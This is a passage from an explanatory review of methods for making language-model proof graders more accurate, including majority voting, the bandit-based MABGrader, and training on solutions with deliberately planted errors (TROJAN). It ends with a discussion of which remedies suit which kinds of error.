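The researchers used little randomness, which made the repeated grades more alike, while the jury study used much more. But how the readings are combined also matters. In the jury study, majority voting over three readings by gpt-oss-120b didn't help either, even though accepting an objection from any one reading caught many more errors.

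Different models also made some of the same grading mistakes. With the marking scheme, the average correlation between two models' grades was 0.64, compared with 0.50 between a model's grades and the experts'. Some pairs were versions of the same model, which raises the 0.64 somewhat. Still, a panel of these graders could easily agree on a grade that is too high.

### Arguing for every grade

The study's own method, MABGrader, gets variety from the prompts instead of from randomness. It works as follows:

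1. The model writes a justification for each of the eight possible grades.
2. The same model, in a separate role, rates how fair a justification is from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 1.
3. After rating every justification once, the program chooses which one to rate next. It picks the grade with the highest value of μ + 0.25√(2 ln t / N), where μ is the average rating so far, N is the number of ratings for that grade and t is the number of the current round.
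4. After 16 ratings, the program selects a grade from the results.

The formula balances retrying the best-rated grades against checking grades with few ratings. Algorithms that make this trade-off are called multi-armed bandit algorithms, after slot machines.

Compared with the best majority vote using any of three prompts, MABGrader raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.28 to 0.35 for Kimi-K2.5. It didn't improve DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, which stayed at 0.66.

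Some of the gain may come from stricter grading, since, according to the study, tied ratings favour the lower grade and most of the models had graded too high. But Gemini's ordinary correlation with the experts also rose, from 0.515 to 0.633, and subtracting the same number of points from every grade wouldn't change that correlation.

Most of the benefit seems to come from making the model justify grades it wouldn't have given. Rating all eight justifications five times each gave Qwen3.5-27B an agreement of 0.56, almost the same as the bandit's 0.57. The bandit needed 16 ratings instead of 40, so it mainly saves computation. The method requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a critic of new research won't have.

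### Training on planted errors

The study's other remedy is to train graders on flawed proofs. Its TROJAN program gives Claude Opus 4.6 a correct solution, the marking scheme and a target score for each part. Claude plants errors to match the target, then criticises and revises the result until it has accepted the solution twice in a row or completed five rounds. This produced 200 solutions from four competitions. Experts who graded 50 of them came within one point of the target about 83% of the time.

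The researchers trained two Qwen models on these examples and tested them without extended reasoning. They also used ProofBench, a set of natural model-written proofs graded by other experts. The table gives agreement with human grades before and after training.

| Test and model | With marking scheme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan-Bench(H), Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Trojan-Bench(H), Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 → 0.47 | −0.11 → 0.06 |
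| ProofBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.47 → 0.53 |
| ProofBench, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.49 → 0.48 |

The improvement on ProofBench shows that training on planted errors can help with natural ones, at least for the smaller model. The first row partly reflects familiarity with the six problems, since the training data included other flawed solutions to them. When the researchers left those solutions out, the smaller model reached 0.23 instead of 0.35.

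Without the marking scheme, agreement on Trojan-Bench(H) stayed close to chance. This suggests that the models learned to apply a marking scheme and to grade less generously, more than to find subtle errors on their own.

The planted errors in Trojan-Bench(H) include 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Agreement on the grade for a whole solution doesn't show which of these errors a model noticed, and even with that information, the smaller groups would have too few errors to compare reliably.

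### Which errors each remedy suits

Repetition should work best on errors that a critic catches only on some readings. Slips in the critic's own arithmetic are a likely example, because a second attempt may not repeat them. But if the critic reads a calculation without redoing it, one check with a program is probably more useful than several readings.

Calling a critic repeatedly does not help much in finding omissions. In Park and colleagues' study, repeated calls tended to miss the same omissions, and telling the critic what to look for helped more than calling it again.

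A critic built on a different model is most promising when an error depends on specialist knowledge, such as a false lemma or a misused theorem, because the second model may have knowledge the first lacks. It is less promising for true but unjustified claims if both models are equally likely to fill in the missing justification. A different model isn't always necessary, since Sun's agent caught a false lemma that simpler critics built on the same model had accepted.

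PRMs and prompted critics both struggle to detect circular reasoning, so combining them may still miss many of the same errors. Searching a dependency graph is more promising, provided the graph is accurate.

ReasonEval-7B, whose training covered redundancy, outperforms other PRMs on it. This is the best hint that training can target one kind of error, but other design choices may have helped, and redundancy is easier to label than a missing case or a gap. A proper test would train copies of one critic on different kinds of error, then compare how often they miss naturally occurring errors of each kind and how often they flag sound solutions.
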